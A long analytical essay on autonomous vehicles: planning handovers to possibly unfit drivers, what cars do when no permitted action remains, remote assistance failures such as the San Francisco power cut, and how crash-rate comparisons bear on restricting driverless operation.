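### Planning for a handover that may fail

In the competence-aware models, every switch to a human driver succeeds. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, instead allow the switch to fail. The state in their model includes whether the human or the vehicle is in control, and each action includes who should be in control next. If the planner selects a switch, the current driver keeps control during the attempt, which has a given probability of success.

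A smaller model covers the seconds of the handover. Its state includes the time remaining, the last message to the driver and the driver's condition. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process because the planner cannot observe the driver's condition directly and instead uses probabilities, which it updates from noisy sensors. At each step, the planner can send another, more persistent message or abort the handover and pull over.

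In a hypothetical example, the planner starts with a 10% probability that the driver is too drowsy to drive. A drowsy driver ignores any one message with probability 0.8, and an alert driver with probability 0.1. After one ignored message, the probability of drowsiness is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. After a second, it is about 88%, and the car would probably use up more road waiting for a reply to a third message without getting one.

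The car then uses the estimated chance of success to choose a route. In the worked example of the trip past the school, the direct route costs 13 if the person takes over for the school zone, and the detour costs 16. If the zone starts five minutes into the trip and the handover fails, the car has to turn back and take the detour, which costs 26 in total. If the handover succeeds with probability *q*, the direct route costs 13*q* + 26(1 − *q*) on average. This is less than 16 only if *q* is above about 77%, so if the driver is less likely than that to take over, the car should take the detour from the start.

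This model needs two changes before it can protect the wedding guest. Wray and colleagues assume that the human can drive in every state of the model, while the vehicle can drive itself only on some roads, so handing control to a drunk driver counts as a success if the driver accepts promptly. To express the ethical limit, a designer would have to remove the human from the list of capable drivers whenever their fitness is in doubt. Wray and colleagues also assume that the car can always abort safely by pulling over, which may not be possible in a tunnel or on a freeway with no shoulder.

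### When the operator's condition changes

The original competence-aware system models a single operator whose ability never changes. Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that can reach a valuable destination only by crossing icy ground, which an expert operator can do and an apprentice cannot. Each is on duty half the time. The original model does not distinguish between them, so it learns that the operator succeeds on ice about half the time, and the robot always takes the safe route to a less valuable destination. The same averaging would misjudge a car's owner who is sober on 19 evenings out of 20, because on the twentieth the model would still predict a usually reliable driver.

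A contextual competence-aware system adds the operator's condition to the state used for planning. This can include whether each operator is tired, busy or on a poor connection, and shared conditions such as the weather and how many other vehicles need help. These conditions can change during a trip, and the vehicle's own actions can affect them. For example, driving into a hazardous area may alert an operator. The planner can therefore arrange the trip so that the vehicle is likely to reach the difficult part when a suitable operator is available.

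In one simulation, a delivery vehicle could call on two remote operators. A local operator had a stable connection but was sometimes busy. The second was always available, but their connection could become unstable at any time. This second operator responded consistently to 80% of approval requests and could drive the vehicle in easy conditions while the connection was stable, but responded consistently to only 70% and could not drive when it was unstable. The vehicle had to give control to a remote driver in school zones and pedestrian zones.

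The contextual system had the lowest average cost on all eight test routes, about 1% to 19% below that of the original model. During learning, the original requested help about twice as often. When the time of day and weather varied between trips, the original chose the best level of autonomy in as few as 70% of its actions, while the contextual system reached 100%.

These results depend on the planner knowing each operator's condition exactly. That is reasonable for "busy" and for connection quality, which software can record, but not for "tired" or "drunk". Mahmud and colleagues also leave the autonomy profile unchanged, and only suggest that its limits could depend on the operator's state. Their system can learn that a tired operator is a poor choice, but it still weighs that against cost. To forbid the choice, a designer would have to add the restriction on κ described above. The planner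 would also need a way to estimate conditions it cannot observe, which the method of Wray and colleagues would supply.

### Fitness in a driverless fleet

A robotaxi never hands control to an occupant, so its riders can be drunk, asleep or thirteen years old. But it may still consult a remote assistant, whose answer can determine whether it moves. In Austin, a Waymo drove past a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Fatigue makes such mistakes more likely, though a rested person can also make them.

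The argument about handovers also applies to remote assistants, except that they are not in the car, so their bad answers endanger only other people. An employer can limit their shifts and require breaks. It can also judge fitness better than a car can, by testing for alcohol and mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. If fatigue cuts an assistant's accuracy from 99% to 90%, the expected number of errors in 50 such questions rises from 0.5 to 5, which a supervisor would notice. Staff have a claim to privacy too, but checking their answers intrudes on them less than a camera pointed at a private driver's face.

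For the most dangerous decisions, a company could require two agents to agree. If each wrongly approved a manoeuvre 2% of the time and their errors were independent, both would do so 4 times in 10,000. The errors would not be independent if both agents were looking at the same blurred video or were at the end of a long night shift.

Requests for help also come in bursts. If a power cut knocks out traffic lights across a city, many cars can need help at once, and the agents then have to answer faster and for longer. A planner that tracked the agents' workload could keep cars away from the affected streets before requests piled up.

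## What the car does when no permitted option is left

When dense fog rules out level 3 and a drunk driver rules out every other level, κ returns the empty set for every manoeuvre that would keep the car moving. Either restriction alone would leave the car at least one permitted option.

A parked car can comply by staying parked, but a car moving at 50 km/h will travel another 14 metres in the next second if the planner returns no action. The planner therefore needs at least one permitted action in every state the car could reach.

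Stopping is the obvious choice, but traffic law restricts that too. Drivers may not normally stop in a junction, on tram tracks or in front of a fire station's doors. If a designer adds these rules as hard constraints, the car can again have no permitted option. If the designer exempts stopping from every restriction, the software won't prevent the car from blocking the fire station. The designer has to decide where stopping is acceptable and give the car other remedies to try first.

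### Staying out of places the car cannot leave

It is easiest to deal with an empty list before the car gets there. An engineer can work out which states are safe to enter by starting from the stopping places and going backwards:

1. Mark every state in which the car is standing somewhere it may wait.
2. Mark any other state in which the car has a permitted action that can lead only to marked states.
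3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.

The planner then avoids every action that could lead to an unmarked state.

Suppose a car that may not drive itself in dense fog has to cross a 3-kilometre bridge with no shoulder. Foggy states on the bridge stay unmarked because the car may neither continue nor wait there. Most clear states on the bridge also stay unmarked, since fog could form before the car reaches the far side. If the model assigns fog even a tiny probability, the car may never use the bridge.

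The designer could instead accept a small risk. At 60 km/h the crossing takes 3 minutes, so if dense fog forms in one hour out of 200, the car will encounter it on about one crossing in 4,000. Or the designer could allow the car, in this case only, to continue to the far side at 15 km/h with its hazard lights on. That relaxes the weather limit for up to 12 minutes, but a car driving slowly off the bridge is probably less dangerous than one stopped on it.

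The planner's state should also include the battery's charge. Some of the dozens of Waymo cars caught in San Francisco's fireworks traffic on 4 July 2026 ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A car's computers and sensors draw power while it stands still, so a planner that budgets charge only for distance would not predict this.

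When the planner predicts a problem, the car can take a detour or wait. Waiting works for restrictions that end soon, such as those during school hours or fog, but not for a withdrawn permit. The car also needs somewhere to wait.

### Asking a person elsewhere

A car that can no longer avoid the problem may request help. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026), a survey of what happens when autonomous vehicles stop, distinguishes remote assistance from teleoperation, in which a person is more directly involved in the driving. Waymo uses remote assistance. It has about 70 agents on duty at any time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*.

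The connection has an average delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). A car at 50 km/h travels 2 to 3.5 metres in that time, which would matter if someone were steering it remotely. The delay hardly matters when the car is stationary and waiting for advice. The length of that wait depends on how soon an agent is free and how quickly the agent understands the scene.

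A remote agent's answer may be wrong, as it was for the school bus in Austin, or useless. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that when robotaxis stalled in San Francisco in December 2025, agents may have been unable to recommend anything the cars would accept. This would happen if a car had no permitted actions left and agents could approve only permitted ones. A company could let agents lift provisional limits, such as a cautious threshold for rain, but not legal ones, though this would risk more mistakes like the one in Austin.

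Remote help can also fail. Blasting News describes a Waymo that could not get through slow traffic near a roadside fire on Interstate 280 in August 2025, despite remote assistance. About 30 minutes after the call, the highway patrol moved it to a car park.

### Choosing a place to stop

If nothing else works, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, the driving that takes it to a minimal risk condition. It has to list the stopping places it can still reach and compare the danger of each. Let *r* be the danger of getting to a place, *h* the danger per minute of standing there, and *t* the expected length of the stop in minutes. The total is

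*r* + *ht*

The table uses invented values on an arbitrary scale.

| Stopping place | *r* | *h* | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane, at once | 0 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 180 |
| At the kerb ahead | 5 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 65 |
| In a car park 1 km away | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The lane is best for stops of less than 2.5 minutes, the kerb for stops of up to 15 minutes, and the car park for anything longer. Waiting in the lane may therefore be a good choice if an answer is likely within seconds, but a bad one if answers take ten minutes. Since the car cannot predict the wait by itself, it could pull over if no answer has arrived after, say, 30 seconds, or the company could send every car the current waiting time.

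The value of *h* also depends on circumstances. A car blocking one lane of an empty street at 3 a.m. does little harm, but at rush hour it could hold up an ambulance. Passengers who get out in a live lane may also be hit. Waymo (2026) instructs riders whose car cannot proceed to stay seated with their belts fastened, but lets them decide whether to leave.

The car may have to break a minor rule to reach a good place to stop. A designer could rank the rules in a rulebook and relax the parking rules first, because stopping at a bus stop for a few minutes rarely hurts anyone. Next, the car might be allowed to cross a solid line onto an empty shoulder, and then to exceed a weather limit or leave its geofence, but only as far as the next exit. The rules against hitting people and against handing control to a drunk person should stay in force.

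A manufacturer cannot exempt itself from the law, so regulators need to write some of the exceptions. Suppose a mapping error takes a driverless car onto a freeway where the state has banned it. The car has to drive on the freeway to leave it. If κ removes self-driving from every freeway lane without exception, the car can comply only by stopping in a lane.

Pulling over is usually safer than staying put, but it can also do more harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi then misjudged its situation and tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her along the road and injuring her further.

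Smith has argued for four years that SAE should set a minimum standard in its definition of the minimal risk condition, so that not every stop would qualify. He reasons that a car that stops in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably Level 3, because it still depends on someone to rescue it. On that view, a robotaxi company could not call its cars Level 4 merely because they stop when they cannot handle a situation.

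### Stopped vehicles in the way

Tandon and colleagues collected 11 publicly reported incidents and sorted them by what had failed: perception (what the vehicle detected and understood), planning (what it decided to do) or control (how it carried that out). They counted control failures in seven incidents, planning failures in six and perception failures in five, with many incidents involving two types. The categories are loose. For example, they labelled it a control failure when about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, but their remedy, pulling over somewhere safe first, is planning. Some of the incidents were not stops, such as one in which a car drove away from police officers.

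The usual fallback is for the vehicle to move less, on the assumption that this reduces risk and that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Tandon and colleagues mainly argue that ambulance and fire crews often cannot adapt, because they need the road within seconds. They therefore want vehicles to recognize people with authority and follow their directions. They cite a neural network that interpreted traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but only in controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. Nobody knows how well it would work in smoke or when an officer is partly hidden.

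Eleven incidents are enough to show that stopping can endanger people outside the vehicle, but not how often it does or how many crashes the same caution prevented. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small, which they blame on the lack of a central reporting system.

Two of the Austin cases that Tandon and colleagues describe need some care. In one, several robotaxis pulled over during severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Tandon and colleagues date this to 2024, but the KXAN television report they cite was published in 2025. They also write that an officer had to intervene and stop a car, but according to KXAN's headline, officers moved cars that had already pulled over.

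In the other case, a Waymo stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting on 1 March 2026. Tandon and colleagues report that the obstruction lasted until responders steered the car away. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* describes footage in which the ambulance reversed out and took another route. Both accounts could be true if responders moved the car after the ambulance left. Neither gives the length of the delay or links it to any patient's outcome.

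### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut of 20 December 2025 is much better documented, because both Waymo and the city filed accounts with the state's utilities commission. A substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they request confirmation from an agent and wait for the answer before proceeding.

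Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops were ordinary traffic delays, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The rest ended in manual retrieval, which happened at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

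The city's side comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments. The table also draws on Waymo's filing and on text messages quoted in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
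| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | The city tells companies to keep their cars away from a fire near Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about a Waymo blocking Grant Avenue |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis |
| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all locations are clear, and had been before 7 |

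Waymo attributes the delays to the surge in requests, but the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before that surge. Reports peaked after Waymo had stopped offering rides, so suspending a service does not immediately clear the streets. Some reports may have reached the city late, but the chief executive's statement that everything was clear before 7 is still hard to reconcile with the reports.

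SFMTA counted 42 incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that responders had moved, while SFMTA found at least four incidents in which responders had moved cars. SFMTA believes its figures are too low because staff had more urgent work than recording stalled cars.

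CBS News instead reported that mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. But many requests must have got through for a backlog to form, so overload better explains most of the delays. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring one. He may be right that the cars could have pulled over, but Waymo itself chose to have them ask for confirmation. It adopted the practice in its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

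### How one rule can stop a fleet

Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing to stop in a given hour. If the cars stopped independently of one another, ten or more would stop in the same hour less than once in 10 million hours. But the cars share software, so a rule such as "ask before crossing if unsure about a dark signal" can affect all of them at once.

The shared rule also overloads the agents who could help. Suppose 70 agents each take two minutes per request, so together they can answer 35 a minute, and the fleet normally sends 25. If a power cut adds 20 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait nearly nine minutes. Cars in other cities wait just as long, unless the company sorts requests by urgency.

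Smith suspects that poor management of such queues can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another in the pictures from San Francisco. Answering requests in order of arrival doesn't help if the first car cannot move until the tenth has gone. The company has to treat the cars as a group and free them in the right order.

Another shared cause of the congestion on 4 July was that dozens of cars had gone to the same event. According to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, Waymo said that congestion had disrupted its normal operations. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic, so the robotaxis did not necessarily cause the jam. But a human driver with a low battery can leave early or park, whereas dozens of cars following the same charging policy may all run low together.

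### What Waymo changed

In January 2026, a Waymo representative told regulators that stalled cars had obstructed responders in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. The company at first claimed that its data on stops was confidential, but published the total three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it apologized but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had per remote agent.

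Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. Its representatives told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by priority.

Having cars ask for approval less often shortens the queue, but it also removes a safeguard. On the autonomy profile, a car that used to cross some dark junctions at level 1, with a person's approval, now crosses them at level 3. Waymo supports the change by pointing out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it has not published how many of those crossings an agent approved. The figure therefore does not show how well the cars manage alone.

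The marked area also helps only with power cuts. Cars blocked traffic again in November 2026, when parts of San Francisco flooded with up to three feet of water (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). A rule that made cars leave the lane whenever answers were slow would cover more causes, including unforeseen ones.

### What emergency crews can require

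Firefighters blocked by a robotaxi first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can release control so a firefighter can drive it away. Each step takes crew members away from the emergency.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency department, told the March hearing that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo replied that responders had asked to be able to move the cars, and that it did not want them to do so by default. An override is worth having even if responders should rarely need it. The dispute is over who pays for the recovery crews that would make the override a last resort.

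In December, one city employee spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold, and a car was still blocking Grant Avenue 21 minutes after the city's first message. California's 30-second limit for answering emergency calls and two-minute limit for directing cars out of an emergency area address these failures, which were two of the clearest that month. Neither limit helps with a car that has no power, because somebody still has to reach it.

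Federal regulators have become more insistent. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA said it had identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency responders and demanded a solution from manufacturers. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* reports that on 14 September an empty Waymo faced a fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway in Austin, and a person had to intervene.

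San Francisco wants the state to go further and require joint exercises and emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argued that after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Waymo told the utilities commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its rulemaking.

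Before it approved Waymo's expansion in August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission asked the company how it would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. Commission staff ruled the protest outside the scope of that decision, because the Department of Motor Vehicles oversees road safety and broader policy belongs in the rulemaking.

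## What restrictions cost and what they protect

Every limit on self-driving prevents some trips and reduces some danger. Svegliato and colleagues measured the loss in simulated trips, but a regulator deciding whether to close a road to driverless cars needs figures for real trips and for the crashes the closure would prevent or cause.

### Measuring the loss of usefulness

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the operational design domain as a subset of a larger operational domain, which includes conditions the vehicle was not designed for. Coverage could be measured as the share of trips people want to make that the vehicle can complete at the time they ask. This is more useful than measuring the share of the operational domain that the design domain fills, which would give equal weight to a farm track and an airport freeway.

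Small exclusions can together rule out a large share of trips. If a service area contained 60% of the places people travel to and from, and the two ends of a trip were independent, only 36% of trips would start and finish inside it. If 90% of those trips could avoid freeways without an unreasonable delay, and the weather were acceptable 95% of the time, the car could serve about 31% of all trips. The true share would be higher because real trips are often short, so both ends tend to fall on the same side of the boundary.

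Published figures on lost coverage are scarce. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a crash study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, provides the nearest figure. It found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements were on interstates and freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than streets, so they probably account for more than 22% of driving. The share of trips lost would be smaller than the share of driving, because some freeway trips can go by street. According to Potter, Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November affected only five of its 15 metropolitan areas.

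Even when a restriction still allows a trip, it may make the trip longer. The hypothetical airport trip takes 45 minutes on streets and 25 on a clear freeway. If each pick-up adds 5 minutes, a car can make ten such trips in five hours by freeway but only six by street. Riders who never use the freeway then wait longer too, because fewer cars are free.

Hours of availability are easy to count but can mislead. Gangnam's autonomous taxis run for seven hours on five nights, or 21% of the week. Pausing service for two 90-minute school runs on 180 days a year would remove only 6% of the year's hours but nearly all of a teenager's rides to and from school.

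An average also doesn't show who loses from a restriction. Waymo's announcements quote the National Federation of the Blind of Texas on independence for blind riders, and Epilepsy Foundation Texas on people whose medical conditions limit their driving. Waymo chose these quotations to promote its service, but the point is sound, because a blind person who is refused a ride has to find someone else to drive or stay at home, while a sighted driver can take her own car.

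### When a ban reduces harm

Suppose a restriction removes *M* miles of driverless travel, with a risk of *r*_A per mile. People drive a share *f* of those miles instead, at a risk of *r*_H per mile. Harm was *M* · *r*_A before the restriction and is *M* · *f* · *r*_H after it. *M* cancels, so harm to road users falls only if

*r*_A > *f* · *r*_H

The value of *f* depends on what riders do instead. It is 0 for a canceled trip and close to 0 for one that moves to a bus that was running anyway. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, and a person using her own car does not replace those miles, which lowers *f*. But *f* can exceed 1 when, for example, a parent drives a teenager to a concert and then drives home, covering the distance twice.

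The table works through two cases with invented risks, in injury crashes per million miles.

| Case | *r*_A | *r*_H | *f* | *f* · *r*_H | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-lying roads during a flash flood warning | 6 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Harm falls by 80% |
| Ordinary streets on a dry afternoon | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Harm triples |

Barring an autonomous vehicle from driving in a flood improves safety, because the car does worse than a human driver in those conditions and most people put off their trips. The same restriction on a dry afternoon puts people at greater risk, because most of the trips go ahead anyway without the car, which is much safer than a human driver in good weather.

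Both risks have to come from the restricted place and condition. An analyst who used the dry-weather risks for the flood would compare 0.3 without the ban to 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 with it, and wrongly conclude that the ban does harm. Adjusting only one of the risks can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the car's risk in ordinary heavy rain is 1, the human risk is 4 and *f* is 0.6. The ban would raise harm from 1 to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. An analyst who used the dry-weather human risk of 1.5 would get 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 and wrongly conclude that the ban lowers harm slightly.

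A broad ban removes safe miles along with dangerous ones. Suppose 0.5% of a fleet's freeway miles pass active closures, where its risk per mile is 20, and the risk on the rest is 0.2. The average is about 0.3. If people would drive half of the lost miles themselves at a risk of 0.8, banning the cars from every freeway raises harm from 0.3 to 0.4 per mile the fleet used to drive. A ban limited to the closures would reduce harm, provided the cars could recognize them.

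Robotaxis can also take the streets instead, which adds a term. If each lost freeway mile leads to *d* extra driverless miles on streets, at a risk of *r*_S, the condition becomes

*r*_A > *f* · *r*_H + *d* · *r*_S

With *d* at 0.6 and *r*_S at 0.3, the full ban in the last example would reduce harm only if the freeway risk exceeded 0.58.

The condition measures only a ban's effect on harm, so it can lead to absurd results. If the car's risk in the flood were 3 instead of 6, it would be safer than a human driver, but the ban would still reduce harm because most of the trips would disappear. By the same reasoning, banning human drivers would reduce harm even more. Somebody still has to weigh the reduction in harm against the trips people lose.

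### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo is the only driverless operator whose crash rate outsiders can estimate, because the others do not publish enough mileage. Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, driven from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways.

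Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, whereas people often leave minor crashes unreported. The three researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes, including doubtful cases. This is a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

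The result for all crashes depends heavily on that judgement. The reports included 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or roughly 7 per million miles, which is more than the human rate. Counting them all would be unfair to Waymo, since more than half of human crashes are never reported to the police. The injury figure is more reliable, but it is based on only 14 crashes.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes.

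Waymo's own comparison is larger and more recent, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas to the end of June 2026, again on surface streets. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The 95% figure means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A Poisson interval around 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human figure is exact, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. The same calculation for all injury crashes, of which there were about 180, gives roughly 80% to 85%. Waymo's staff did the analysis, using peer-reviewed methods and data that others can download.

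The break-even value of *f* is *r*_A / *r*_H. If people would drive more than that share of the lost miles, a ban raises the number of injury crashes. The table shows the break-even value for both studies, with rates per million miles.

| Area | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo / human | Break-even *f* | Waymo's study: Waymo / human | Break-even *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 / 1.33 | 19% | 0.56 / 1.95 | 29% |
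| San Francisco | 0.31 / 1.27 | 24% | 0.67 / 6.71 | 10% |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 / 1.73 | 23% | 0.86 / 2.49 | 35% |
| All areas studied | 0.28 / 1.49 | 19% | 0.67 / 3.77 | 18% |

The overall break-even values agree, but the human crash rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area. Waymo used the county, gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raised the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. That last adjustment explains a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the gap probably comes from which streets each study compared. If the choice of streets matters this much within one metropolitan area, neither figure should be applied to a school gate or a flooded underpass.

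Insurance claims are a third measure and do not depend on reading crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Against newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re worked on the comparison with Waymo, so this evidence is not fully independent either.

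Driverless crashes are less likely to involve an injury partly because the cars often carry nobody. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crashes from every company that reports to the federal government. Among fairly serious crashes, 28% of driverless ones involved an injury, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with someone aboard, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This finding applies to the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and crashes in which any airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent.

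The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, even though the crash rate per million miles was falling. The total number of crashes matters if the new miles replace bus rides or come from trips nobody would otherwise have made. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase overall traffic by more than 80% before it caused a net rise in crashes. At Waymo's own injury rates, the threshold is much higher, because its cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But any mile that doesn't replace human driving adds a small risk.

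### School runs, storms and construction zones

None of these comparisons covers the conditions in which authorities have wanted to restrict the cars. Both crash-rate studies exclude freeways, so the figures of 68% and 82% do not measure the risk that California's order addresses. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. It also acknowledges that its benchmark does not adjust for time of day and that its cities get little or no snow.

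Teoh and colleagues recorded the road surface in each crash but did not have separate mileage for wet and dry roads. Two of Waymo's 64 crashes, about 3%, happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human drivers' crashes. If 3% of Waymo's miles were also on wet roads, its crash rate was the same there as on dry roads. But if Waymo kept its cars off the road in the worst rain and drove only 1% of its miles on wet roads, its crash rate there was about three times its average. Nobody outside the company can tell which scenario is closer to the truth. The 41% of its crashes that happened in the dark are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a robotaxi may do much of its driving at night.

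A high crash rate in one setting can barely change the overall average. Suppose 1% of Waymo's miles were near schools at drop-off time, and its crash rate there were ten times its average. Those miles would account for about 6 of the 64 crashes. The rate near schools would be 12.8 per million miles, three times the human average, and the study would still report a 68% reduction.

Collecting enough evidence for one condition takes a long time. If the human injury rate near schools at those hours were 1.5 per million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 2 million miles there without an injury crash to be 95% confident of doing better. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, with 0.5% of them near schools at those hours, would need 100 school weeks, or nearly three school years. By then the company would have changed its software many times. Waymo's comparison already pools every release,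 so it combines the weeks when its cars were misjudging school buses with years of driving on other versions.

Jang cites one study that did separate the conditions, in which Abdel-Aty and Ding matched 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their accidents were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn and dusk, and 1.98 times as frequent when turning. The sample mixed driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver, so the results cannot be applied to robotaxis. They do show that automated vehicles can do better on average but worse at certain times of day, which matters for the school run because it often falls at dawn in winter.

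Crash rates also leave out violations that hurt nobody, such as the entries into the Route 101 closure and most of the incidents in Austin where vehicles passed school buses. To assess these, a regulator would need the rate of violations per encounter, which has not been published.

### The case for accepting some risk early

In 2017, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modelled deploying automated cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers versus waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary, deploying earlier could prevent more harm.

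A hypothetical fleet drives 100 million miles a year, all of which people would otherwise drive at a rate of 1.5 injury crashes per million miles. If its cars are 10% safer than those drivers, the fleet prevents 15 injury crashes a year, or 75 over five years, whereas keeping the cars in the laboratory for those five years would prevent none. Early deployment prevents even more crashes if the driving also helps the company improve the cars.

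The conclusion depends on public tolerance. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes behind them. If the hypothetical car eventually becomes 80% safer, it will prevent 120 crashes a year. Suspending it for one year at that stage would allow more crashes than the five early years had prevented. A restriction that prevents a crash like Uber's or Cruise's can therefore save lives later, even if it leads to some deaths now.

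RAND had to assume how safe the cars would be, but advocates can now cite actual mileage. Waymo estimated in an earlier update that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every 8 days while driving 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a restriction that removed a million miles a week would lead to one more such crash about every 32 days if people drove all the lost miles. If they drove half, the extra crashes would be less than half as frequent. The estimate uses average risks, so it applies much better to a blanket withdrawal than to a ban on flooded roads.

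Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, used the IIHS study to make a similar case in July. He complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record. Smart Cities Dive reports that he wants the vehicles judged on data from millions of miles instead of "a single viral video". That is a fair argument against banning a fleet over one clip, but it is weaker against California's freeway order, which was based on a series of incidents.

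### Limits on who may bear the harm

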